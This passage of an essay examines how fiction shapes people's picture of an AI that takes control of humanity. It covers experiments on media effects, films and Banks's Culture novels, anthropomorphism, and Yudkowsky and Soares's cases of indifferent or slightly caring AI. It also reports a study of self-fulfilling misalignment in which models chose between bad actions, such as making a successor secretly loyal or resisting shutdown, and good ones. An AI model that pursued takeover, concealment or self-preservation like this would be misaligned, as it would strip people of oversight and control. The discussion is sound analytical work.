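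The evidence from that third experiment is weaker than it first appears. Students who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest and armed rebellion only about five points higher than students who had seen nothing. Neither difference was statistically significant, even though Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. Part of the gap between the fiction and news groups arose because the news group scored slightly below the students who had seen nothing.

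Students in the third experiment also rated how effective each kind of action is, a factual question rather than a moral one. *The Hunger Games* made no significant difference compared with seeing nothing. The average rating for the effectiveness of violent protest and rebellion was 41 among students who saw the story and 38 among those who saw nothing. The rating was nine points higher with the story than with the news reports. Students may have found rebellion a little more admirable after watching it succeed on screen, but there is little evidence that the film convinced them it works.

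Jones and Paris found no evidence for other effects that people expect of dark fiction, such as reducing trust in politicians or people's sense that they can influence politics. Agreement with the value of open debate even rose by about three points. Few participants seem to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since only two of the 973 asked about the study's purpose guessed a hypothesis correctly.

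Jones and Paris measured these attitudes in the same sitting as the film, but an Italian experiment lasted much longer. According to PsyPost's *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action*, Vezzali and colleagues randomly divided 89 high school students into a group that read the books during the school year and a group that didn't. The readers tended to become angrier about inequality and more willing to act against it. They also attended meetings to discuss key passages, so the discussions may have caused some of the change.

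### What people can picture and what they expect

Most of these experiments asked people to rate something on a scale. Interviews show better how people use films when they think about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. Half were interviewed in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

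Fifty of the 60 participants in Vicsek and Pinter's study brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. About a third used a title in place of a description. Some students used films to describe custodial outcomes. One, asked to describe a bad future, answered only "Like the Matrix!" Another pictured robots and AI doing everything while people sat at home with no purpose, as in *WALL-E*.

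The students had far more trouble imagining good futures. Many hoped for better healthcare or less housework, but they described these briefly and stayed close to the present, with smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it largely to a shortage of stories about good futures. One student had the impression that four out of five robot films are about robots taking control, which helps to explain why a bad future came to mind so easily.

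Most students thought the films exaggerated and that the worst futures were unlikely or 100 to 200 years away. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, six considered it entirely unrealistic, and most of the rest thought it exaggerated a real problem. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed relentlessly negative.

This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the good-story bias, in which people see a film and then think its plot is more likely. The students discounted the plots quite heavily. But they could picture hardly anything else, and the milder problems they did expect were often reduced versions of the ones in films. Bostrom suggested giving somewhat less credence to dramatic possibilities, and these students had done that, but it couldn't help them think of the dull possibilities that nobody had filmed.

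Vicsek and Pinter's study has no comparison group of people who grew up without science fiction, and such a group may not exist. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The interviews therefore can't show that films caused the imagination gap. People might find disasters easier to describe than contentment even without Hollywood, and film-makers might make disaster films for that reason. Sixty students in one city are also a narrow sample.

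### From robots to keepers

None of these studies asked people how an AI keeper would treat them or how likely a custodial outcome is. Applying the results to those questions means guessing how people would respond to a subject that differs in several ways from care robots and Patrick Henry.

Readers repeat a story's errors even when they know the correct answer, but nobody knows the correct answers about AI keepers. Appel and colleagues expected a film to have less influence on people who already understood a technology, and perhaps more on people who needed an understanding of it and had none. Everyone belongs to the second group when the subject is life under an AI keeper. The fantastic settings of most such stories should weaken their effect somewhat, but this depends on readers having other knowledge that they can keep separate from the story.

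Experience can't correct people's picture of an AI keeper either. Vicsek and Pinter found that students in the second set of interviews relied less on films and more on what they had seen ChatGPT and similar programs do. Some had found these programs less dramatic than the films, while others thought the programs made the films more believable. People can't make the same comparison for an AI keeper unless one takes power, and by then the comparison would come too late to be much use.

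Stories therefore seem likely to strongly affect what people picture when they hear of an AI keeper, and to make that picture feel clearer than it should. They probably also affect how people feel about such a keeper, by something like the few points on a hundred-point scale that Jones and Paris measured for a single sitting. We know almost nothing about whether stories change people's estimates of how likely each kind of keeper is. The 2024 survey found only small differences in perceived likelihood, and the Budapest students mostly refused to treat films as forecasts.

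A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred people to watch a film about a smothering AI keeper, a film about a hateful one, or a film without machines. Two weeks later, they could ask each person to estimate the percentage chance that a machine ever takes control, and then the chances that such a machine would be hateful, smothering or indifferent. Separate questions matter because a film could change the later estimates without changing the first. A viewer may put the chance of a takeover at 2 percent both before and after the film, yet become convinced that a machine in control would smother people.

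## How does the need for a hero and a struggle distort the picture?

Most plots follow a person who wants something and meets opposition, and readers read on to find out whether the person gets it. They would know almost immediately if nobody stood in the way or if the opponent were certain to win. A writer therefore needs a struggle whose outcome stays open, which makes a superintelligence with decisive power over humanity an awkward opponent.

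Teachers of writing put the demand more bluntly. In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky quotes the novelist Orson Scott Card as saying "Stories are about people's pain" and Jack Bickham, who wrote guides for novelists, as saying "Every scene must end in disaster". As a child, Yudkowsky couldn't write fiction because he made things go well for his characters, as he wanted them to in life. Card taught him that his characters had to hurt, but he kept solving their problems scene by scene until Bickham's advice taught him to make the problems worse. Yudkowsky also cites a rule that events in a story must be exaggerated about tenfold to affect a reader at all.

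Yudkowsky concludes that "the best story and the best life will be produced by different criteria". He asks readers when an assassin last shot at them, and whether their lives feel emptier without it. He was writing about utopias, but the point applies to life under any AI keeper, kind or cruel. The good-story bias affects which futures reach an audience. The need for a struggle also changes those futures, because a writer has to adjust the keeper's power until a human can plausibly fight it.

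### Somebody is awake and objects

A hero has to know there is something to fight. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in capsules, draw power from their bodies and feed them a shared dream of the late twentieth century. Rebels wake Neo, a programmer, and the film follows him. The first sequel puts the population of the rebels' city at about 250,000, while one of the machines' agents speaks of billions who live out their lives unaware. If the capsules held two billion people, about one person in 8,000 would be awake, and viewers spend nearly all their time with those few.

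Stories about a hero's struggle can easily lead viewers to overestimate how much resistance there would be, by suggesting that under any keeper some people, including the viewer, would see the truth and object. A keeper far more capable than humans would understand how people come to suspect things, and it could control what they read and heard so that they never became suspicious. Or it could leave everyone well informed and free to complain, because complaints would change nothing.

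Iain M. Banks's Culture novels come closer to the second case. The Culture is a galactic society of humans and machines in which very capable AIs, called Minds, run the ships and artificial worlds. In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks explains that any citizen can call a vote on any issue, and that machines usually carry out the result. But he calls the levers of power "very short", and says that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when passengers suggest a detour. Would-be tyrants mostly end up playing elaborate games. Objectors are awake and free to speak, but they would have trouble leading a plot against the Minds.

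### One choice decides the outcome

In *WALL-E* (2008), humans live aboard the *Axiom*, a starship whose machines feed them and carry them about in floating chairs. The autopilot follows a secret order never to return to Earth. After a small robot brings evidence that plants can grow there again, the captain struggles to his feet and switches the autopilot to manual, and the humans return to Earth.

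A reader might infer that the right person at the right moment could undo a keeper's rule. This error is also too hopeful, and it could do harm before any machine took power, since people might take fewer precautions against a mistake that looks reversible. A far more capable keeper would have little reason to let its rule depend on a switch within the captain's reach, and it would probably notice his change of heart before he acted on it. Banks said that a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about (*In conversation with David Conyers*, 2011).

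There is also a problem of definition, since people can't take back an AI keeper's power. The captain took back the autopilot's power, so the autopilot was never a keeper in this sense, and neither is any other machine that a hero overthrows. These films show what it might be like to live under a machine that only seems to have decisive power.

A writer who includes an overwhelmingly powerful being has to find something for the humans to do. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky gives the example of C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where the lion Aslan musters the army and defeats the White Witch, while the four children who are supposedly the heroes are "just along for the ride". He thinks the Culture has the same problem, because its Minds "usurp the role of main character" and leave humans with jobs that any Mind could do better. *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues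 that the Minds could build artificial agents more effective than any of the human ones in the books. The humans' missions matter in a novel because the author has arranged for them to matter, but a real keeper would have no obligation to give humans a role.

### The keeper has a weakness

In *The Matrix*, Neo learns that the agents who hunt him must obey the rules of the simulation, which he can bend. Outside the simulation, the rebels can disable machines with an electromagnetic pulse. In *WALL-E*, the captain of the *Axiom* can turn off the ship's autopilot with a manual switch. A viewer may conclude from examples like these that every keeper has a flaw and that people who look hard enough will find it.

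A screenwriter designs both the hero and the machine, and gives the machine a flaw that a brave person can discover and use within two hours. This distorts the picture because, although real machines have flaws and a superintelligence might too, nothing would match those flaws to human abilities. The keeper would also be better than people at finding its own flaws, and would have every reason to repair them first. The Minds in the Culture novels have no such convenient weakness, which may make the novels worse. *The Culture*, an archived web page about the series, quotes a commentator who lists the Minds' excessive power as one of the books' problems as novels.

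Banks argues that rebels succeed in the end because the forces of repression "need to win every time", while their opponents need to win only once. He was describing human states and companies that try to hold on to breakaway settlements in space, before the Culture existed. The argument works well if every attempt has a similar chance of success. If each rebellion has a 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is about 63 percent. But if the ruler learns from each failure and halves the chance of the next rebellion, the chance that any of them succeeds stays below 2 percent, however many there are. These figures are invented, but they show how much Banks's argument depends on a ruler that doesn't learn.

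### Everything comes to a head within a lifetime

In *WALL-E*, the *Axiom*'s passengers are celebrating the 700th anniversary of a five-year cruise. Generations have been born, grown old and died on the ship. The film-makers dramatized only the last few days of the voyage, so the audience sees a long, stable arrangement just as it ends.

A viewer could underestimate how long such an arrangement might last, and infer that people who live under a keeper can expect to see it end. A human tyrant ages, quarrels with possible heirs and eventually dies, but a machine that could repair and copy itself might do none of these things. If its rule lasted a century, nobody would remember any other life. Its permanence could be a comfort if it treated people well, but if it treated them badly, their great-grandchildren would have no more reason to expect relief than they did.

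*The Matrix Reloaded* (2003) addresses part of this difficulty. Neo learns that there were five heroes like him before, that the machines destroyed the free city each time, and that they use the rebellion to keep the simulation stable. A keeper that plans for rebels is far more like a superintelligence than one that is surprised by them. But the story still needed an ending, so in the third film the machines lose control of a rogue program and need Neo's help to stop it, which allows him to win a truce.

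Each of these distortions makes human chances against a keeper look better than they would be. The advice from Card and Bickham also makes daily life look worse, because a hero needs something painful to escape from. Someone who relies on stories may therefore overestimate both how miserable life under a keeper would be and how easily people could end its control.

### Who gets to be the main character in the Culture

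Banks's novels are a useful test because he wanted the Culture to be a good place to live. In his essay he gives its population as thirty trillion. People there are healthy, live for three and a half to four centuries and work only if they want to. If the main characters were at all typical, most of them would be ordinary contented citizens.

| Novel | Main characters |
|---|---|
| *Consider Phlebas* (1987) | A shape-changer fighting for the Culture's enemies |
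| *The Player of Games* (1988) | A famous game-player, bored with his life in the Culture |
| *Use of Weapons* (1990) | A soldier from outside, whom the Culture hires |
| *Excession* (1996) | Mainly the Minds of starships |
| *Inversions* (1998) | A doctor and a bodyguard at two courts on a backward planet |
| *Look to Windward* (2000) | An alien soldier sent to attack the Culture, and an exiled alien composer |
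| *Matter* (2008) | Royal siblings from a less advanced world, one of them now a Culture agent |
| *Surface Detail* (2010) | An enslaved woman from another society, seeking revenge |
| *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) | A musician from a civilization about to leave the physical universe |

By this count, none of the nine novels has an ordinary contented citizen as its lead. The game-player comes closest, but he is bored before the plot begins. Readers could disagree about who leads some of the books. *Excession*, for example, has several prominent humans, but a scholarly article by Fetlińska treats the machines as the protagonists. Contented citizens appear in the background, especially in *Look to Windward*, where they go to parties and concerts and take up dangerous sports.

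Many of the plots depend on Special Circumstances, the secret service within Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilizations. In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath (2017) calls its agents the closest thing to heroes in most of the novels. Yet Banks writes in his essay that Contact is a very small part of the Culture and "no more typifies its host than an armed service does a peaceful state". A reader who knew the Culture only through these agents would get a misleading picture of ordinary life there.

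When io9 asked Banks why he kept choosing characters who distrusted or opposed the Culture, he replied that books which only praised it would induce "nothing but yawns". He said he wrote about constant wars because he needed "tension and conflict", and that the vast majority of the Culture's business was "totally, boringly peaceful". He also told Conyers that trillions of people having a brilliant time would be boring to write and read about.

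Banks invented his hero before the society. In an interview published in 2014, he told Jude Roberts that he had imagined Zakalwe, the soldier in *Use of Weapons*, as an ultimate warrior and wanted him to be on the side of the good guys, so he invented the Culture to give Zakalwe an employer. Banks also said he gave characters traumatic pasts as an excuse to make them do extreme things, since he had led an easy life and couldn't imagine doing such things himself.

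Banks liked the Culture so much that he told Roberts "La Culture: c'est moi", yet he gave its satisfied majority almost nothing to do. This shows how strongly the need for a hero and a struggle can influence a writer. Because Banks invented both the contented trillions and the agents, the mismatch between them isn't evidence of how people would feel under a keeper.

### If a future has no stories, is it worth living in?

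Yudkowsky also considers a reply to his own position. When he was younger, he pictured advanced AI as a safe genie that granted people's wishes. Such a world would have no stories, because anyone could wish their problems away, but he thought this mattered only to novelists. He later came to think that if he couldn't imagine a single story he would want to read about a future, perhaps he wouldn't want to live in it.

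He sets this out as an argument. If nothing ever goes wrong in a world, or nobody there feels pain or sorrow, it has no stories anyone would care to read. People wouldn't be happy living in a world they wouldn't care to read about, so a good life must contain a little pain. He doesn't fully endorse the argument, and by the end of the essay he is still unsure whether people should keep any pain at all.

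The second step is the doubtful one. An agent in *The Matrix* makes a similar claim when he says that the machines first built a perfect world without suffering and that human minds rejected it. The screenwriters invented this, though viewers may remember it as a discovery about human nature. It also conveniently explains why the machines' simulation looks like an ordinary city with office jobs.

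A retired bus driver who grows vegetables, has lunch with his sister on Sundays and sings in a choir would make a poor subject for a film, but plenty of people would be glad to have his life. Yudkowsky himself observes that people can go for a long time without a major disaster and "still seem to do pretty okay". Banks, explaining to Roberts why he wrote about violent people, said that most of us live, have children and die without much to distinguish us, and "that's the way it should be". So a life that is dull to read about isn't necessarily a bad one to live.

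In his essay, Yudkowsky also suggests that happy stories may be scarce because happiness "can't shout loud enough" for a human reader. Intense pain is much easier to cause than equally intense pleasure, and people feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. If he is right, the shortage comes from how readers respond and is weak evidence about whether the futures would be good to live in.

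A weaker version of the reply still holds. Yudkowsky suggests that a story may need only striving, with no pain or disaster. The bus driver's life includes some striving. Blight kills his tomatoes one summer, and the next year he tries a different variety. It would make a poor film, but he could tell his sister about it over lunch. Suppose instead that a machine tends the same bed, silently corrects all his mistakes and grows perfect tomatoes whether or not he turns up. He has nothing left to tell her. The missing story does point to a real loss in this case, and many people would feel that his life had become worse.

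Heath argues that hobbies can't give meaning to a life, because a person could stop and it would make no difference. But the bus driver is proud of the tomatoes he grows, even though the shops already sell better ones. Banks makes a similar point about art in the Culture, where people create things because they enjoy it, knowing that almost any Mind could do better. The bus driver doesn't need the world to depend on his tomatoes, though he may well need to know that they wouldn't grow without him.

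Being unable to think of a story set in a particular future doesn't show whether that future is peaceful, empty or hopeless. A prisoner who spends forty identical years in a cell would also give a novelist little to work with. Someone who can't imagine a story about life under a particular keeper would do better to ask what people there would try to do, and whether their efforts would affect how things turned out.

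## Why do fictional keepers love or hate the people they keep?

A struggle also needs an opponent whose aims the audience can follow, so writers usually give a keeper strong feelings about the people it keeps. In an extreme case, Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a supercomputer called AM has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has tortured for 109 years. AM tells them that engraving the word "hate" on every tiny stretch of its millions of miles of circuits would not express a billionth of what it feels for humans. The narrator explains that people built AM to fight a war and accidentally gave it a mind, but the mind was trapped and could do nothing with its creativity, so it wants revenge.

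The keeper in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film based on a novel by D. F. Jones, is more like a stern father. The United States gives Colossus, a computer, control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world by threatening to fire the missiles. It kills people who disobey, but it also promises to end war, famine and disease. It watches its designer, Charles Forbin, through cameras and controls his daily routine. At the end it tells him that people will come to love it, and Forbin answers "Never!" The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) are gentler, but they look after people so closely that they leave them little freedom.

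Revenge and fatherly concern are easy motives to understand, because most people have met somebody with a grudge or had an adult make rules for their own good. The plots also depend on the machines' feelings. Forbin can defy Colossus because it wants his respect. Ellison's narrator can briefly defeat AM by killing the other captives, because AM wants them alive to suffer.

### Triangles with personalities

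People see motives even in things without minds. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944), 34 female students watched a short film and wrote down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap like a door. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" by the end. The others described living things, nearly always people, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

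Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and asked what each was like. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, mean, dominating, a bully or something similar. Even those who thought the other two shapes had provoked it usually called it a bully. Thirty-three thought the disc went into the rectangle because it was afraid or wanted protection. These women were following instructions, so the first group is better evidence of how readily viewers see shapes as people unprompted.

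A disc that enters a rectangle could be hiding, looking for something or following orders, and the movement would look the same. Viewers thought it was hiding because the triangles were fighting. Heider and Simmel compare this to looking out of a train window, where the changing views make sense once the passenger relates them to distant objects. A motive makes sense of a series of actions in the same way, because it stays constant while the actions change.

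By stating that the machine hates people, the author keeps readers following the same story. If a novel left its keeper's motives unexplained, readers would probably supply their own, and these might not fit the plot. When Heider and Simmel showed the film backwards to 44 other women, all but two still saw human actions in the cardboard shapes, but their stories varied much more than when it ran forwards. One was about Man, Woman, Evil and Fate, another about an executioner and his prisoner, and a third about parents quarrelling over a child.

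### Why people give machines human feelings

Psychologists call this habit anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics, motives or emotions to something that isn't human. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a theory with three factors to explain when people are more likely to do it.

One factor is how easily people think of what they know about humans, and how well that knowledge seems to apply. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, Epley says that people can view the world only through a human lens, and that eyes or a voice can be enough to make an object seem human. Colossus communicates in writing for much of the film, until Forbin's team builds it a voice.

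Another factor is the desire to predict and understand what is going on, which *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* describes as a major cause of anthropomorphism. Waytz, Epley and others later found in *Making sense by making sentient* (2010) that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. The remaining factor is the desire for company, so a lonely person should be more likely to treat a machine as a companion.

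The theory isn't about fiction, but an AI keeper seems likely to trigger all three factors. Nobody has met a superintelligence, so human minds are the nearest thing people know. Anyone under the keeper's power would badly want to predict what it will do, and someone cut off from other people might also want it as a friend.

Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, add that seeing something as humanlike affects whether people hold it accountable and whether they think it deserves moral consideration. Writers can therefore have a character accuse a humanlike keeper, plead with it or forgive it, all of which would make little sense with a flood.

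Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider anthropomorphism a serious obstacle to predicting AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's online supplement is the website that answers readers' question about horses. In another entry there, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they explain that people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works best when the two are similar.

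Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that old science fiction magazines had covers with bug-eyed monsters carrying off beautiful women because the illustrators put themselves in the monster's place. The illustrators probably had no theory of why a giant insect would want a woman. They found her attractive themselves and saw nothing odd in the picture. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the covers never showed men carrying off scantily clad giant bugs.

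Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument that AIs will resent being made to work without pay and take revenge, even though it would support their conclusion. A machine can be highly intelligent, they say, without anything like the brain circuits behind human vengefulness. AM's grudge depends on the same assumption that an intelligent machine would be vengeful in the way humans are. Yudkowsky and Soares find a similar mistake in *The Matrix*, whose machines are supposedly too cold for emotion yet feel disgust at human emotions. They expect a real superintelligence to be indifferent to people.

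Their example of a mind without feelings is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When it sacrificed a pawn against him in an earlier match, Kasparov thought this "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found the move by searching through possible positions, and had no passion for chess. A human player who stopped caring about winning would play much worse, but Deep Blue's method didn't depend on caring. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a machine could seek new information without enjoying discovery. If they are right, a keeper could also guard people for centuries without being fond of them.

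### Caring about almost the right thing

A keeper without human feelings would still need some reason to keep people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the hopeful suggestion that an AI might pick up millions or billions of preferences from training, including a weak one for "free people getting what they want". It would then devote perhaps a billionth of the universe's resources to that preference, which could still be plenty for the human race. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences so freely, but they grant it for the sake of argument and ask what such an AI might do.

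A keeper might want to grant any wish that anyone made, within a budget of energy and matter, and have no preference about whether people survived the results. Without safeguards, humanity would end the first time somebody wished for its destruction. A keeper that loved people would refuse that wish, or at least ask whether the person meant it, and one that hated them would have no reason to grant the pleasant wishes that came before.

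Or an AI keeper might govern people for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, when its training began in earnest. Yudkowsky and Soares call permanently fixing the values of our century "outright dystopian" in another entry, and ask readers to imagine that someone had frozen morality thousands of years ago. Many ancient societies thought slavery was normal, and nobody could have abolished it under a keeper that enforced their values. The closest human equivalent is perhaps an executor who carries out a dead person's will to the letter. The executor may have no feelings about the heirs, and their complaints don't change the will.

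A third possibility is that the AI preserves people but edits them first. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human conservation. Many people want to protect nature but, given the power, might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI with a preference for preserving humans might likewise change whatever in them conflicted with its other preferences.

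AM also alters its captives, and turns one brilliant, handsome man into something like an ape. The reader understands that it does this to hurt and humiliate him. The keeper that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would edit people for reasons that had nothing to do with whether they suffered, and the edited people might feel perfectly content. It wouldn't be acting out of love either, since it would be replacing people with versions it preferred.

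In their other, stranger cases, the AI might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Or it might copy human minds into a computer and leave them alone, so that whoever first learned to control the simulated world would become its dictator until the stars died out. In a separate thought experiment, which they consider implausible, an AI has every human value except a liking for novelty, and it repeats the same "best" day forever.

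Some of their cases are more familiar. In one, the keeper lets humanity develop but keeps steering it towards the AI's own odd preferences. People might recognize a controlling parent here and call this a bad kind of love. But even a controlling parent shares most other values with the child. A father who pushes his daughter into medicine will usually stop if the strain makes her seriously ill, because he also cares about her health. The AI might have no other preference that would make it stop.

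Yudkowsky and Soares think these outcomes rarely occur to people because we usually deal with other humans, "with whom we invisibly share an enormous reef of values". Someone who asks a friend for help doesn't need to add that the help shouldn't involve brain surgery. To illustrate the difficulty, the computer scientist Conitzer reverses the roles and writes imaginary memoirs by humans designed to serve ants. He finds no version that seems completely satisfactory from the ants' point of view. In the first memoir, the narrator is building a bridge for a colony when he hears a cry and runs with his spear to attack an anteater, which he regards as evil incarnate.

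Yudkowsky and Soares say their cases are examples, not predictions. They expect that an AI would never start caring about people even in this limited way, and that the result would be much weirder if it did. So it would be a mistake to replace *The Matrix* with the nematode paradise as a picture of the future.

These cases need only be possible to show that a keeper caring about us a little doesn't guarantee us a good life. They don't show how often a little care would turn out well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that very few kinds of caring would lead to a wonderful future, but even a long list of bad outcomes can't establish this. Training might favour some kinds of caring over others, and people disagree about whether it would favour the good ones.

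### What the flour beetles did

Yudkowsky and Soares refer readers to an experiment on beetles to explain why people overlook such outcomes. The experiment relates to an old dispute about why animals don't breed until they starve. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many species had evolved to limit reproduction so that the local group wouldn't outgrow what its environment could support. Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, counts this among the misconceptions that biologists later corrected with mathematical models and tests. An animal that holds back for the good of the group usually leaves fewer descendants than neighbours that don't, so the tendency to hold back should die out.

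A scientist can change those conditions in a laboratory by choosing which groups get to continue. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, did this with flour beetles every 37 days. He favoured the groups with the most adults in one set of populations and the groups with the fewest in another. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

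The adult beetles in the small groups evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Somebody who found Wynne-Edwards's idea appealing might have expected them to lay fewer eggs instead and have plenty of food to share. But a beetle that lays fewer eggs will have fewer descendants than its neighbours, while eating its neighbours' young keeps the group small and gives the beetle a meal.

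Wade had selected for small populations, and cannibalism produced them as well as restraint would have. People who hear "keep the population small" think of smaller families, because eating children is so unacceptable to humans that they hardly consider it. Someone who imagined kind beetles would have predicted their behaviour wrongly, but the beetles weren't acting out of cruelty or hatred either.

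Training an AI is similar in that developers reward behaviour they like, which strengthens whatever inside the system produced it, and that may not be what they had in mind. But one experiment on beetles can't show how often sympathetic guesses fail. Unlike beetles, today's AI systems have also been trained on a great deal of human writing about how to limit a population.

### Machines that learn from stories

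The best reason to think a real keeper might resemble the fictional ones is that it might be developed from a language model. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, including fiction and discussions of fiction. To continue this writing well, a model has to represent how people behave when they are loving, jealous or vengeful. A keeper developed from such a model could have learned humanlike motives from humans. The pulp illustrators' guess would then be less silly, because the keeper, unlike a real alien, would have been trained on writing that included their magazines.

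Stories might help cause what they depict. A model that has read thousands of accounts of machines turning against people may learn that this is how AIs behave, and then behave that way when it is told it is an AI. This idea is called self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled study of it.

The researchers compared four language models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. One example they give of what the filter targeted is HAL 9000, the computer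 that kills astronauts in *2001*.

The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the data. In one set of documents, AIs facing important decisions behaved badly, and in the other they behaved well. The documents imitated texts such as research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, told them they were AI assistants, and had them choose between a good action and a bad one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations. The table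 gives the percentage of bad choices.

| What the model read | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI can strongly affect its choices, but documents about badly behaved AIs had a fairly weak effect. Adding them raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points in the scenarios they covered and made no difference in the others. Choosing at random would produce 50 percent, so the 51 percent doesn't show that the model preferred bad actions overall. Ordinary web text may already contain so much about dangerous AI that more of it adds little. The documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect that carried over to the new scenarios.

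Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the rate by 14 points in one set of scenarios and 18 in the other. This result bears most directly on existing stories, but the filter also removed news and technical writing. Ellison's fiction may have contributed less to the 45 percent than safety researchers' detailed descriptions of how an AI might deceive its developers.

Before releasing models, companies train them further to be helpful and safe, and Tice and colleagues put all four models through one version of this process. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model initially trained only on ordinary text then made bad choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one also trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice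 and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. When they instead added such documents near the end of the initial training, the harm lasted, so the timing seems to matter, though nobody yet understands why.

The experiment has limits, most of which Tice and colleagues acknowledge. The models only picked between two written options and couldn't carry out a plan. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance. They also left out several methods that leading companies use, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards a model for correct answers as it practises.

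None of the scenarios tested for love or hatred, either. The bad options mostly offered an AI something useful for many goals, such as resources, survival or freedom from shutdown, so an AI could choose them without any feelings about people. The results show that text about AI can affect which actions a small model selects, but not whether it could give any model AM's rage or Colossus's fatherly manner.

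The results are even harder to extend to a superintelligence. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that early training influences larger models more, which would make stories more important. But a superintelligence might go through far more training of other kinds and perhaps rewrite its own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an early AI's concern for people would survive these changes, and resentment it had learned from novels might not survive them either.

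Soares wrote a parable in 2023 about how human writing could shape a machine without making it humanlike. A program that predicts text becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which roughly human-shaped figures dance for no audience. The shows satisfy drives the program acquired in training. The parable is also fiction, but it describes a gap in the argument from training data, because a machine could learn human patterns without learning why they matter to humans.

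If stories do influence the AIs trained on them, novels about hateful keepers could make such keepers more likely, whether or not the novelists had any insight into AI. Gentle stories could likewise make gentle keepers more likely. A team called Hyperstition supplied Tice and colleagues with hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs for some of their experiments.

A keeper could also learn a role from fiction without having the feelings that go with it. A machine that tortured people because it had learned that ruling machines do so would be as terrible to live under as AM. But there might be no anger for its captives to calm or wrong for them to put right.

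## What is lost when fiction leaves out indifferent machines?

An indifferent optimizer is a system whose goal gives no weight, positive or negative, to human welfare. It searches for actions that produce more of what it pursues, such as computing power, proofs of theorems or steel. The word "indifferent" makes such a machine sound safer than it is, because an indifferent person usually leaves others alone. The machine wouldn't change its plans to spare people in its way, just as a road crew with no feelings about earthworms doesn't steer the road around them.

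An indifferent machine makes a poor character because it has no quarrel with anyone and nothing to say to them. Unlike Colossus or AM, it would answer a hero's speech only if answering served its goal, and then it would say whatever worked best. Good stories about things without motives, such as storms and epidemics, are about the people who face them. A novelist who wrote about a ruling machine this way would have trouble showing readers that it was in charge.

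### A game and a pony story

In *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game by Frank Lantz, the player is the machine. The game draws on Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The player starts by clicking a button that makes one clip, then sets a price, buys wire and adds devices that make clips automatically. At this stage, humans matter as customers and as supervisors, who allow the machine more processors and memory as they come to trust it. The machine can gain trust by curing cancer and gains more by curing male baldness.

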